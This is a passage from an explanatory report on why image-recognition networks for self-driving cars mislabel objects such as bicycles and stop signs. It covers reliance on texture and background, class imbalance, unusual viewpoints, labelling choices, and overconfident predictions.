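The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the researchers smoothed the images to reduce texture, but lost far more accuracy when they broke up local shape. This suggests that the network did not rely mainly on texture. Across ImageNet, 88% of the 1,000 labels likewise depended more on local shape than on texture.

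But the two treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52% of a picture's texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of its shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, which could confuse a network by themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether shape or texture matters more to ResNet-50. The comparison with people is more reliable because people and the network were given the same altered pictures. The basic ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than people in all four conditions, and the gap was widest for local shape.

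Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has a shape. Much of what they call texture is what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network relying on small details more than people do, which is the part of the original claim that still holds.

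Convolutional networks' preference for texture depends on how they are trained and is not inherent. Geirhos and colleagues had already changed the preference by changing the training images, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained with the modern method kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was removed. Networks trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Some newer designs, and models trained on both text and images, are closer to people in the features they rely on.

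For a stop sign, the small details may be the corners of the octagon, the strokes of the letters and the evenness of the red paint. This would help explain the results of Chen and colleagues, who changed only the red area.

### Backgrounds

Photographers tend to take pictures of cows in fields and boats on water, so the background alone can predict the label. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks use the background. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad kinds, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one set, the new background came from another photograph of the same kind, so a dog stayed in a typical place for dogs. In a second set, it came from a photograph of a randomly chosen kind.

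Both sets contain pasted objects with unnatural edges, so the difference in scores between them measures only the effect of an unsuitable background. ResNet-50 scored 82.3% on the first set and 76.3% on the second, a gap of 6 points. The five networks trained on all of ImageNet had gaps of 6 to 14 points, and those trained only on the nine kinds had gaps of 13 to 22 points.

ResNet-50 had scored 96.2% on the original photographs, so moving the objects to another background of the same kind lowered its accuracy by 14 points. The cutting and pasting may have caused some of that loss. Xiao and colleagues also report that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. They counted an image if the network labelled the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background, so some of these errors may also come from the pasting.

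Backgrounds also carried information by themselves. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed identified the kind of object 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers could find a background that made the network give the object the label associated with that background. Like the sticker attacks on signs, this is a worst case, because the researchers were free to choose the background.

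Training networks on images with randomly mixed backgrounds made them depend less on the background. Their accuracy rose by 17.3 percentage points on such images but fell on ordinary photographs, where the background is usually a good clue. More accurate networks were generally better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they were misled less by unsuitable ones.

The effect has persisted in later models. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with software, and pasted in other objects. They ranked the pairings by how different the new object was from the original, which they measured by comparing the last-layer weights that ten trained networks used for the two labels. Related kinds of object have similar weights. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, with a drop of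 9 to 19 points from the best-matched pairs to the worst-matched.

In one vision transformer, Bersch and colleagues checked which label each patch of an image supported. In some of the network's errors, many patches still supported the correct label. Using the patches to re-rank the network's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although the researchers measured this on the images they had used to develop the method.

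These results may not apply directly to roads. Bersch and colleagues found that natural scenes caused most of the interference. With some backgrounds, accuracy instead rose as the object became less related to the scene, and this happened more often in human-made surroundings.

For some labels, a network can respond strongly to the surroundings even when the object is hidden. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) covered the objects in ImageNet photographs and found that the background still produced a strong response for a few labels, including "basketball", in nearly every case. The response to "basketball" often came from the players and the court. A network could similarly learn to associate the layout of a junction with stop signs, and report a sign where there is none.

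### Unfamiliar places

Photographs from unfamiliar places avoid the problem of pasted edges. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used fixed wildlife cameras triggered by heat or motion. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites in the region. The new sites had a similar mix of animals overall, but different scenery, light and sometimes cameras.

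| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removes most of the background, but errors on cropped pictures still more than doubled at the new sites. This suggests that the background was not the only problem. The scenery left inside the crop may explain part of the increase, but lighting, camera type and viewing angle probably matter too. Some cameras used infrared light at night and others a white flash, so the same species could look quite different.

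Beery and colleagues also give the example that later papers on shortcuts often repeat. A commercial image-labelling service correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for cows on a beach did not include "cow". The example has only three photographs, and the wildlife pictures are much better evidence. Researchers still use the wildlife pictures to test whether models work in new places, as *WildIng* did in 2026.

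A car's vision system trains on images from a moving camera, which show far more backgrounds than images from ten fixed cameras. The roadside detector that failed after training on video-game images is a closer parallel to the car's system, because it had learned a texture that every simulated roadside shared.

### Surrounding objects

Other objects in the scene can also affect a label. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) tested detectors on a photograph of a living room with an elephant pasted in at different positions. The detectors had been trained on COCO, which has a label for elephants. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. In some positions the detector also stopped finding a cup or a book, and in one the label on a chair changed to couch.

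The researchers repeated the test with objects pasted into 29 images and counted how often the detections of the original objects changed. By a fairly loose standard, they changed in 20.6% of positions, but in only 4.5% of the positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones. Most of the changes therefore occurred when the pasted object covered another object, but some affected objects it did not touch.

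Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. A detector classifies each region from features that also respond to pixels outside the region, so a nearby object can alter those features. Removing duplicate boxes can also spread a change across the image. If the elephant hides part of a chair and the chair's box disappears, a box that the chair's box had eliminated may survive and eliminate another.

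A test on a partly visible cat supports the first explanation. The detector labelled the cat a zebra, even after the researchers blanked out everything outside its box. When they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they next filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog". Pixels both inside and outside the box could therefore change the label, even though the cat's own pixels stayed the same.

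Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that pasted edges may have caused some of these errors, and their study has no control like the one in *Noise or Signal*. They also got similar errors when they copied an object to another place in the same photograph, so the errors do not require an unfamiliar combination of objects.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, used photographs in which an object happens to appear without its usual companion, instead of pasted images. COCO-Stuff, an extended version of COCO, has 2,209 images of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. A network that raises its score for "skis" whenever it detects a person will rarely be wrong on such data.

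To find the labels that depend most on a companion, the researchers trained a classifier and calculated a ratio for each pair of labels:

bias(skis, person) = average score for "skis" in images of skis with a person ÷ average score for "skis" in images of skis without a person

A ratio of 1 would mean the person makes no difference. For the 20 labels with the strongest dependence, mean average precision was 66.2 points when the companion was present and 24.5 when it was absent. An independent replication, *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), found similar gaps for attributes of animals. Its score for "hunter" was 34.8 in images of big animals and 3.4 in other images, close to the original study's 32.9 and 4.1.

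The missing companion may not explain the whole gap. Objects photographed alone often appear from unusual viewpoints, and some are very small. Average precision also tends to be lower when the object is rarer in the test images, even if the classifier's scores are no worse. Singh and colleagues chose the 20 labels that depended most on a companion object, so other labels should depend on one less.

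They also tried several ways of reducing the dependence. Three of these are in the table, with mean average precision in points.

| Training method | Companion absent | Companion present |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Leave out images that show both objects | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Give images without the companion ten times the weight | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Keep part of the network's features for objects without their companion | 28.8 | 66.0 |

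Leaving out the images with both objects made the two scores nearly equal, but mostly by sharply lowering the higher one, because it removed most of the training pictures of skis. The last method still benefited from the companion object, but recovered only about 4 of the 42 points between the two standard scores.

These models labelled whole images, and their training labels did not specify where each object was. A detector trained with boxes gets more direct information about which pixels belong to an object, so it may rely less on other objects that usually appear with it. The elephant experiments suggest that boxes do not remove this reliance entirely. A bicycle lying in the road would be a useful test, because most bicycles in traffic have a rider.

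### Do people rely on context too?

People also use context, and for small objects they may benefit from it more than networks do. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people COCO photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to name an object at a marked position. Some saw the whole picture, and others saw only the object in its bounding box. The researchers gave the same task to their own network, which processes the object and its surroundings in separate streams.

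People and the network both gained most from context when the object itself was hard to make out. For objects 16 to 32 pixels across, people named only 14% correctly without the surroundings. Seeing the whole picture multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 and the network's by 2.5. For objects 224 to 288 pixels across, the factors were only 1.1 and 1.05. The numbers aren't perfectly comparable, because people could type any word while the network chose among 55 labels. The network was also designed to use context, so it may not be typical.

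Relying on context is therefore not a fault in itself. The more important difference between people and networks may be how they perform when the context is missing or misleading. People also do worse then, and *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (2024) cites experiments in which an unsuitable background reduced their accuracy. But in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that missing context affects people much less than it affects networks. Xiao and colleagues likewise argue that their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise most of the objects without them. They inferred this from the images and did not measure it.

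None of these experiments used recordings from a car, and context works differently on the road. In a general collection of photographs, a street in the background makes a bicycle or a stop sign more likely and a sofa less likely. In a car's recordings, nearly everything has a street behind it, so the street can't help distinguish a bicycle from a stop sign. Finer clues, such as height above the ground, a pole or a nearby junction, still can.

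These clues matter most at a distance. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 60 metres away is 25 pixels wide, about the size at which context helped people most. A network that uses the junction as a clue may find the sign earlier than one that doesn't, but it may give a lower score to a temporary stop sign at roadworks far from any junction.

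## How does the training data decide which objects are mistaken?

A network's errors depend on how often each object appears in its training images, on the angles, places and light in which it appears, and on the labels annotators could choose from.

### Common and rare objects

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents 100,000 short driving videos from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States. Annotators drew boxes around the objects in one frame of each video and gave each box one of ten labels. The table covers nine of these labels in the collection's 10,000 validation images. The counts come from *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023). The scores are the average precision, at an overlap of 0.5, of a detector trained on human labels, and come from *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025).

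| Label | Boxes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 102,506 | 73.9 |
| Traffic sign | 34,908 | 54.4 |
| Traffic light | 26,885 | 50.1 |
| Person | 13,262 | 51.1 |
| Truck | 4,245 | 55.6 |
| Bus | 1,597 | 52.8 |
| Bicycle | 1,007 | 33.3 |
| Rider | 649 | 31.3 |
| Motorcycle | 452 | 32.0 |

There are about 35 traffic signs for every bicycle, and the three rarest labels in the table have by far the lowest scores. The tenth label, "train", is even rarer, and the detector scored zero on it. But frequency can't be the only cause. Buses score almost as high as traffic signs, which are 22 times as common, probably because a bus is large and many signs are small. Bicycles are also harder to see than cars. In the part of BDD100K where annotators followed objects through whole videos, they marked about 79% of the bicycle boxes and 65% of the car boxes as partly hidden.

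The number of boxes can also overstate how varied a collection is. Those videos contain 33,000 bicycle boxes but only 1,800 different bicycles, so each bicycle appears about 18 times on average, usually with much the same street behind it.

BDD100K puts all traffic signs under one label, so a detector trained on it can't tell a stop sign from a parking sign. Collections that label each kind of sign separately have far more examples of some kinds than others. *YOLO-CCA* (2024) notes that nearly half the labels in TT100K, a collection from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Tencent, have fewer than ten examples. The researchers kept only the 45 labels with more than 100. *Towards Real-time Traffic Sign and Traffic Light Detection on Embedded Systems* (2022) describes a collection with 70 kinds of sign, whose makers excluded labels with fewer than 25 examples from the test set. These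 choices are reasonable, because a score based on a handful of examples would be mostly noise, but they mean that a published score may leave out the signs a detector is most likely to get wrong.

With few examples, a classifier may also fail to learn what distinguishes a sign from similar ones. In *Object Recognition from very few Training Examples for Enhancing Bicycle Maps*, Reinders, Ackermann and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on German signs that matter to cyclists, with an average of 15 examples per label. It sometimes recognised one sign inside another, because the bicycle symbol on the cycle path sign also appears on the signs for bicycle streets and for paths shared with pedestrians. The researchers used this error as evidence of the correct sign. If the system finds a cycle path sign inside a possible bicycle street sign, it raises the bicycle street score by up to a fifth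 of the cycle path score.

### How frequency changes the answer

Suppose a training set contains 3,000 signs and 100 bicycles, and a certain kind of blurred patch appears for 1% of the signs and 5% of the bicycles. The patch fits "bicycle" five times better than "sign". But the network sees 30 signs that look like this and only 5 bicycles. If it can't tell these 35 patches apart, it has to give them all the same probability p of being a sign, and its total loss on them is

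−30 ln p − 5 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 30/35, or about 0.86, so the network learns to label the patch a sign. Bayes' rule, which combines how common each object is with how well it fits the evidence, gives the same answer:

P(sign, given the patch) = (30 × 1) / (30 × 1 + 1 × 5) ≈ 0.86

Here 30 and 1 are the relative numbers of signs and bicycles in the training set, and 1 and 5 are how well the patch fits each. If the training set had equal numbers of both, the probability of "bicycle" would be 5/6, or about 0.83, and the label for the same patch would change from "sign" to "bicycle".

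How often an object appears in the training data matters much less when the image is clear. If a patch fits "bicycle" 1,000 times better than "sign", the network should give "bicycle" a probability of 1,000/1,030, or 97%, even if the training data has 30 signs for every bicycle. An uneven training set therefore mainly affects how the network recognises objects that are distant, blurred or partly hidden.

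Labelling the blurred patch a sign is the best guess on streets with the same mix of objects as the training data, and it is right there six times out of seven. On a cycle route with equal numbers of bicycles and signs, it would be wrong five times out of six. It may also be a bad choice on ordinary streets, because the two mistakes don't do equal harm. If mistaking a cyclist for a sign is more than six times as harmful as the reverse, the car should treat the patch as a bicycle, even though the probability that it is one is only 14%.

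Developers can build this into training by giving the rare label more weight in the loss, as *Resolving Class Imbalance in Object Detection with Weighted Cross Entropy Losses* (2020) does for seven kinds of road user in BDD100K. If each bicycle in the example counted 30 times, the network would give "bicycle" a probability of 0.83 and label all 35 blurred patches as bicycles. It would then make 30 errors that might cause needless braking instead of 5 that could endanger a cyclist. But weighting adds no new pictures, so the network still has only 100 bicycles to learn from.

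A detector is usually more likely to mistake a bicycle for background than for a sign, because background regions are far more common in the training data. When a patch is blurred, the detector therefore favours "background" and misses the bicycle, unless the developers limit the share of background regions in training.

### Unusual angles

A label can have thousands of examples that nearly all show the object from the same few angles. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether AI vision systems recognise objects from other angles. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects that have an ImageNet label and could appear in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They used graphics software to draw each object in any position they chose, on a plain background.

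The researchers first tested Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, on artificial images of upright objects seen from ordinary angles. It labelled 83% of these correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so the artificial images were not a problem in themselves. The researchers then rotated and positioned each object at random. The median share of correct labels across objects was only 3.09%.

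That figure exaggerates the difficulty a network would have on a road. The random positions included upside-down buses and tiny, distant objects, and most of the correct answers were for closer objects. In another test, the researchers started from positions that the network had labelled correctly and changed one angle at random. Turning an object about its vertical axis caused an error in 69% of cases, and tipping it forwards or backwards did so in 83%. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees. However, many of the starting positions were already odd, so turning an upright car by 10 degrees would probably cause fewer errors.

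Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, a detector trained on COCO, on the 13 objects that had a matching COCO label and were detected well in ordinary views. None was a bicycle. The matching label for the street sign was "stop sign". The table gives the percentage that YOLOv3 labelled correctly.

| Object | Ordinary views | Positions Inception-v3 got right | Positions Inception-v3 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
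| School bus | 100.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Motor scooter | 100.0 | 60.0 | 28.4 |
| Street sign | 86.1 | 86.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 93.8 | 81.0 | 24.5 |

The last column shows that Inception-v3 and YOLOv3 tend to fail on the same views, although their designs and training images differ. This is probably because the photographs in both collections show objects as people usually photograph them. The column covers only positions that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, so it doesn't give YOLOv3's error rate on random positions.

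Real photographs can produce these errors too. The researchers collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and drew the same kind of object in the same position. When the photograph looked unlike those in ImageNet, Inception-v3 also mislabelled the drawing in 98.3% of cases.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app specified the room, the camera angle and how to turn the object, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The collection has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, including bicycles. ImageNet has labels for 113 of these kinds, and on those, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own photographs. In a preliminary test with seven people, human accuracy was about 95%.

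It is less certain how much of the drop came from the angles. For each kind of object, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, rotations and camera angles from best to worst, then averaged the rankings over all kinds. The gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But ranking settings by their scores produces a gap even if the settings make no difference, because some will score higher by chance. With only about 160 photographs of each kind of object, or 40 per room, chance alone could produce a gap of 10 points or more. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't have this problem, but unfamiliar backgrounds, worse cameras and unusual examples of the objects may also have contributed to it.

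Cameras on cars also record some views more often than others. A forward-facing camera mostly records cyclists from behind or from the front as they ride along the road, and less often from the side at junctions. Bicycles lying on the road and stop signs bent by a collision are even rarer.

### Night, other countries and groups of people

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of training only on daytime images. They trained one detector on 30,000 daytime images, another on 30,000 from other times, and a third on 30,000 chosen at random. The scores are average precision over a range of overlap thresholds, most of them stricter than 0.5, so they are lower than those in the earlier table.

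| Training images | Tested in daytime | Tested at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The daytime detector lost 7 points in the dark. Training on dark images recovered only 1.7 of them, and training on the random mix recovered 2.4. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the darkness itself, which hides detail that no training set can restore, rather than from a lack of dark training images. Training on more than 30,000 images might still have recovered more.

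A similar comparison between city and non-city images showed that the best training set for a place is not always one recorded there. On non-city images, the detector trained in cities scored 26.5, while the one trained outside cities scored 24.3. This may be because city streets contain more objects to learn from.

Differences between countries especially affect sign recognition. Yu and colleagues compared BDD100K with Cityscapes, which comes from German cities, and found that models trained on one did much worse on the other. In their example images, the model trained on Cityscapes failed to recognise American traffic signs. This is unsurprising, since most American warning signs are yellow diamonds and German ones are red-bordered triangles. Both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP, so a model trained in one country may recognise the other's stop signs better than most of its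 other signs.

Researchers often use these two collections to test whether a detector can adapt to a new country, but they usually leave out signs. *CAT* (2024) follows earlier work in excluding both traffic signs and traffic lights. It reports that a training method designed to counter label imbalance significantly improved results for less common labels, including riders and bicycles, when a detector was adapted from German to American streets.

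Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. BDD100K has one label for all pedestrians, whatever their age. Suppose a detector misses 5% of adults and 20% of children, and one pedestrian in twenty is a child. It misses 5.75% of pedestrians overall, barely more than its rate for adults. Finding the difference would require recording which pedestrians are children and calculating their miss rate separately. The same applies to differences by clothing, skin colour or lighting.

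### The list of labels

Before annotators start work, someone decides which labels they can use. Suppose the list contains only "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", and a picture shows a person pushing a bicycle. "Pedestrian" leaves out the bicycle, which hides part of the person's legs and makes the whole shape longer. "Cyclist" suggests someone riding at cycling speed.

If the labelling instructions don't cover a person pushing a bicycle, different annotators will choose different labels. If half of them choose "pedestrian" and half "cyclist", the loss is lowest when the network gives each label a probability of 0.5, and ten times as many pictures with the same split would not change that. In use, small changes in the image could then switch the top label back and forth between frames. The forecast of how far the person will move in the next two seconds would switch too, between about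 3 metres for a pedestrian and 10 for a cyclist. In 2018, an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road.

A detector trained with separate labels for "person" and "bicycle" can draw two overlapping boxes for a cyclist. Non-maximum suppression normally keeps both because their labels differ. Later software has to determine that the person and the bicycle are moving together.

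Existing collections differ in how they label bicycles and riders. *Amodal Panoptic Segmentation* (2022) uses two sets of driving images, one with the labels "cyclist" and "two-wheelers" and the other with "rider" and "bicycle". *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) takes objects from BDD100K and merges bicycles and motorcycles into one label, "bike", because there were too few images of each. It leaves out riders because a picture of a rider also contains a motorcycle. These choices make sense for a study of classifiers, but in a car the same labels would not show whether someone is riding the bike or whether it is a motorcycle, which can travel several times as fast as a bicycle.

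When software labels the training images, the wording of the object names can affect how well a detector recognises those objects. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* compares detectors trained on human labels with detectors trained on labels that other models produced from the names of the objects. On bicycles, the best detector trained on automatic labels scored 25.1, compared with 33.3 for human labels. On riders, the best scored 4.4, compared with 31.3. The researchers suggest using more descriptive names where automatic labels are missing.

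### Collecting more rare cases

If errors come from rare objects, developers can try to collect more examples of those objects. Collecting examples at random is inefficient because nearly all of them will be common objects. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), working at the automated taxi company Waymo, looked for a better method in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. Their detector finds vehicles in lidar measurements, not camera images. In one test, they treated vehicles more than 7 metres long as rare objects. About 96% of the vehicles in their data were between 3 and 7 metres long.

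The researchers first trained a detector on 10% of the recordings, with human labels for every vehicle. They ran it on the other 90% and extracted its features for each vehicle it found. A second model, called a normalizing flow, then estimated how common each combination of features was:

rareness = −log p(features)

A vehicle whose features differ from those of most others gets a low p and therefore a high rareness. The examples ranked rarest included flatbed trailers, a motorcycle underneath a trailer and some annotation errors. People labelled the rarest 3% of the remaining vehicles, software labelled the rest, and the researchers retrained the detector on everything.

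Large vehicles made up 30.6% of the vehicles chosen this way, compared with 2.6% of those chosen at random. The version in the table also excluded vehicles that were more than 50 metres away or had few lidar measurements.

| Human labels | Average precision for large vehicles |
|---|---|
| 10% of recordings | 43.6 |
| 10% of recordings and the rarest 3% of other vehicles | 57.1 |
| All recordings | 60.2 |

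A small amount of well-chosen labelling therefore recovered most of the difference, and choosing 6% instead of 3% closed it completely.

Choosing the vehicles that the detector got most wrong did not help. Jiang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing rare objects from hard ones. More examples teach the detector what a rare object, such as a flatbed trailer, looks like, but they don't help with a car that is hard to detect because a van hides almost all of it. The blurred patch that could be a bicycle or a sign is hard in the same way. More data would give a better estimate of how likely each is, but would not let the detector tell which one it is.

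These gains may be larger than those for most rare objects. Large vehicles are uncommon, but the researchers still found hundreds of them in existing recordings. Selecting by size alone improved results for large vehicles but not for ordinary ones, so each kind of rare object may need its own examples.

Results from camera images are more mixed. Yu and colleagues trained a model to label every pixel, using 7,000 images. When they added 70,000 images with boxes around objects to the training data, the model's score rose from 22.1 to 28.1 for riders and from 35.5 to 43.4 for motorcycles, but fell slightly for bicycles, from 49.9 to 48.9. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on some of their household photographs. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 images of each object, 45% with 16 and 50% with 64, so further gains required many more images. Retraining the earlier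 layers as well might have helped more.

Alcorn and colleagues tested whether training a network on some objects in odd positions helps it recognise others in odd positions. They retrained AlexNet, an older network, on images of their 30 objects in positions that had caused errors. The median error rate for those objects in random positions fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. For seven new objects with the same kinds of label, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise the 3D models it was trained on from almost any angle, but this barely helped it recognise other models of the same kinds of object. Most labels had only one model, so the network had little chance to learn, for example, what different school buses have in common. Alcorn and colleagues accept that training on many more models might give a better result.

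If rare kinds of object are numerous enough, no collection will contain them all. Suppose that 10 unusual kinds of object each appear once in 1,000 kilometres of driving, 100 kinds each appear once in 10,000 kilometres, and so on up to a million kinds that each appear once in 100 million kilometres. Each of these six groups produces one encounter per 100 kilometres, because each tenfold increase in the number of kinds is matched by a tenfold drop in how often each one appears. A collection of N kilometres has a chance of about e^(−N/d) of missing a kind that appears once in d kilometres. Multiplying each group's encounter rate by this chance and adding the results gives the rate at which a car would still meet kinds of object that the collection has missed.

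| Kilometres collected | New kinds met per 100 km |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 million | 2.3 |
| 10 million | 1.3 |

Each tenfold increase in driving removes only one encounter per 100 kilometres. Nobody knows whether real roads follow this pattern exactly, but Barbu and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of training data, as it would with a tail of this kind.

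## Why can a wrong label come with high confidence?

No training set covers every object a car will meet, and models often fail to give unfamiliar objects low confidence. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a sign-recognition system that labelled a decorative roadside board in India as a direction sign with a confidence of 0.89.

Their system uses a detector to find anything that resembles a sign, then a ResNet-50 classifier to give it one of 41 labels. The researchers trained both on the Indian Nighttime Traffic Sign Dataset, which contains 14,044 labelled signs. The classifier's labels include "advertisement" and "unknown" as well as sign types such as "speed breaker" and "left curve", so it had better options for the board than "direction".

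The board appeared in a test video that the researchers recorded to include familiar signs in unusual forms and signs with no label in the list. The system labelled 37% of the signs in this video correctly, compared with 75% in dense city traffic. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop, because these figures count missed signs as errors and the signs in this video were smaller on average.

Mishra and colleagues attribute the error to the board's resemblance to the direction signs in the training data. It was also a blue rectangle with white text and similar proportions, so the model gave nearly all the softmax probability to one label. They call confident mislabelling the main failure on unknown signs, but this frame is their only example and they don't count how often it happened.

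Tracking would probably have preserved the mistake. The system locks a label once it appears in at least three of the last five classified frames with an average confidence above 0.6. Another sign label can then replace it only if its average confidence is at least 0.05 higher (about 0.94 here), and "unknown" can't replace it. In dense traffic this method raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, because most of the labels it locked were correct.

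### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 labels it gives with a confidence of 0.9, 90 should be correct. If only 75 are correct, the model is overconfident, and if 97 are correct, it is underconfident.

The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups labels by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 100 labels at 0.9, of which 75 are right, and another 100 at 0.6, of which 55 are right:

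calibration error = ½ × |0.75 − 0.90| + ½ × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.10

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were mostly overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 0.165 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Two networks tested on ImageNet had errors of about 0.06.

Training can make a network overconfident because the loss keeps falling as confidence in a correct label rises. Raising that confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can therefore still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. It is then also more confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues found that larger networks were more overconfident, which fits this explanation, although they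 don't claim to have proved the cause.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a number T before softmax. Engineers choose T using held-out images. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0 for bicycle, 1.0 for stop sign and 0.1 for person, a T of 2 lowers the confidence in "bicycle" from 0.66 to 0.50. The order of the scores stays the same, so the label does too. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013.

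Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that several recent families, including vision transformers, were more accurate than the networks from 2017 and also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Vision transformers also lost calibration more slowly than most other families when the images were blurred or otherwise degraded.

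Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three still newer models had the opposite fault and were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older vision transformer. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs of the same kinds of object, calibration error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer models and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

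The improvement occurred because unfamiliar images raised every model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which offset the newer models' underconfidence. Correcting that underconfidence in advance can therefore make calibration worse on such images. When Hekler and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a model called EVA, its calibration error on the most heavily degraded images was 0.034 higher than without the scaling.

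Even a well-calibrated model can be confidently wrong about the decorative board, because calibration is an average over many images. If a model gives 100 labels with 0.9 confidence and 90 are right, the ten errors could all be decorative boards. ImageNet calibration tests also use photographs of objects that have a label in the model's list. When an object has no label, every specific label is wrong, so engineers can't use good calibration on ImageNet to predict how confident the model will be about that object.

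### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of network assigns nearly 100% confidence to some label when its input is extreme enough. Between layers, these networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As long as the same numbers stay above zero, the whole network is equivalent to a single layer that computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each label.

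Suppose someone multiplies every pixel value by a growing number α. The network has a limited number of patterns of zero and non-zero values, and beyond some α the pattern stops changing. From then on, each label's score is a straight line in α, and the score with the largest slope eventually leads by a growing margin. For example, if the bicycle score is 0.3α + 1 and the stop-sign score is 0.2α + 2, the bicycle score gains 0.1 on the stop-sign score each time α increases by 1.

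| α | Bicycle score | Stop-sign score | Confidence in "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 16 | 12 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 31 | 22 | 0.9999 |

Temperature scaling can't prevent this. Dividing the scores by 2 halves the gap between them, but a larger α can restore it.

The proof makes three assumptions. First, every layer of the network must be piecewise linear, as ReLU and ordinary convolution layers are. This excludes vision transformers. Second, no two labels can have exactly the same weights in the final linear region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Third, pixel values must be able to grow without limit, but in a real image they only run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

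Hein and colleagues tested whether networks still give high confidence when pixel values must stay within the valid range. They multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut every pixel value back to that range. Across four networks with ordinary training, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. So valid images can produce the effect, although the ones in this test don't look like anything on a road.

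The theorem is therefore a poor explanation for the decorative board's high score. It shows that confidence needn't fall as an input becomes less like the training data, but the board scored high because it closely resembled that data.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Engineers can add a test for out-of-distribution inputs, which are images unlike anything in the training data, including images of objects the model has no label for. The simplest test flags any image for which the model's highest confidence score is below a threshold, but Bendale and Boult found this fairly weak.

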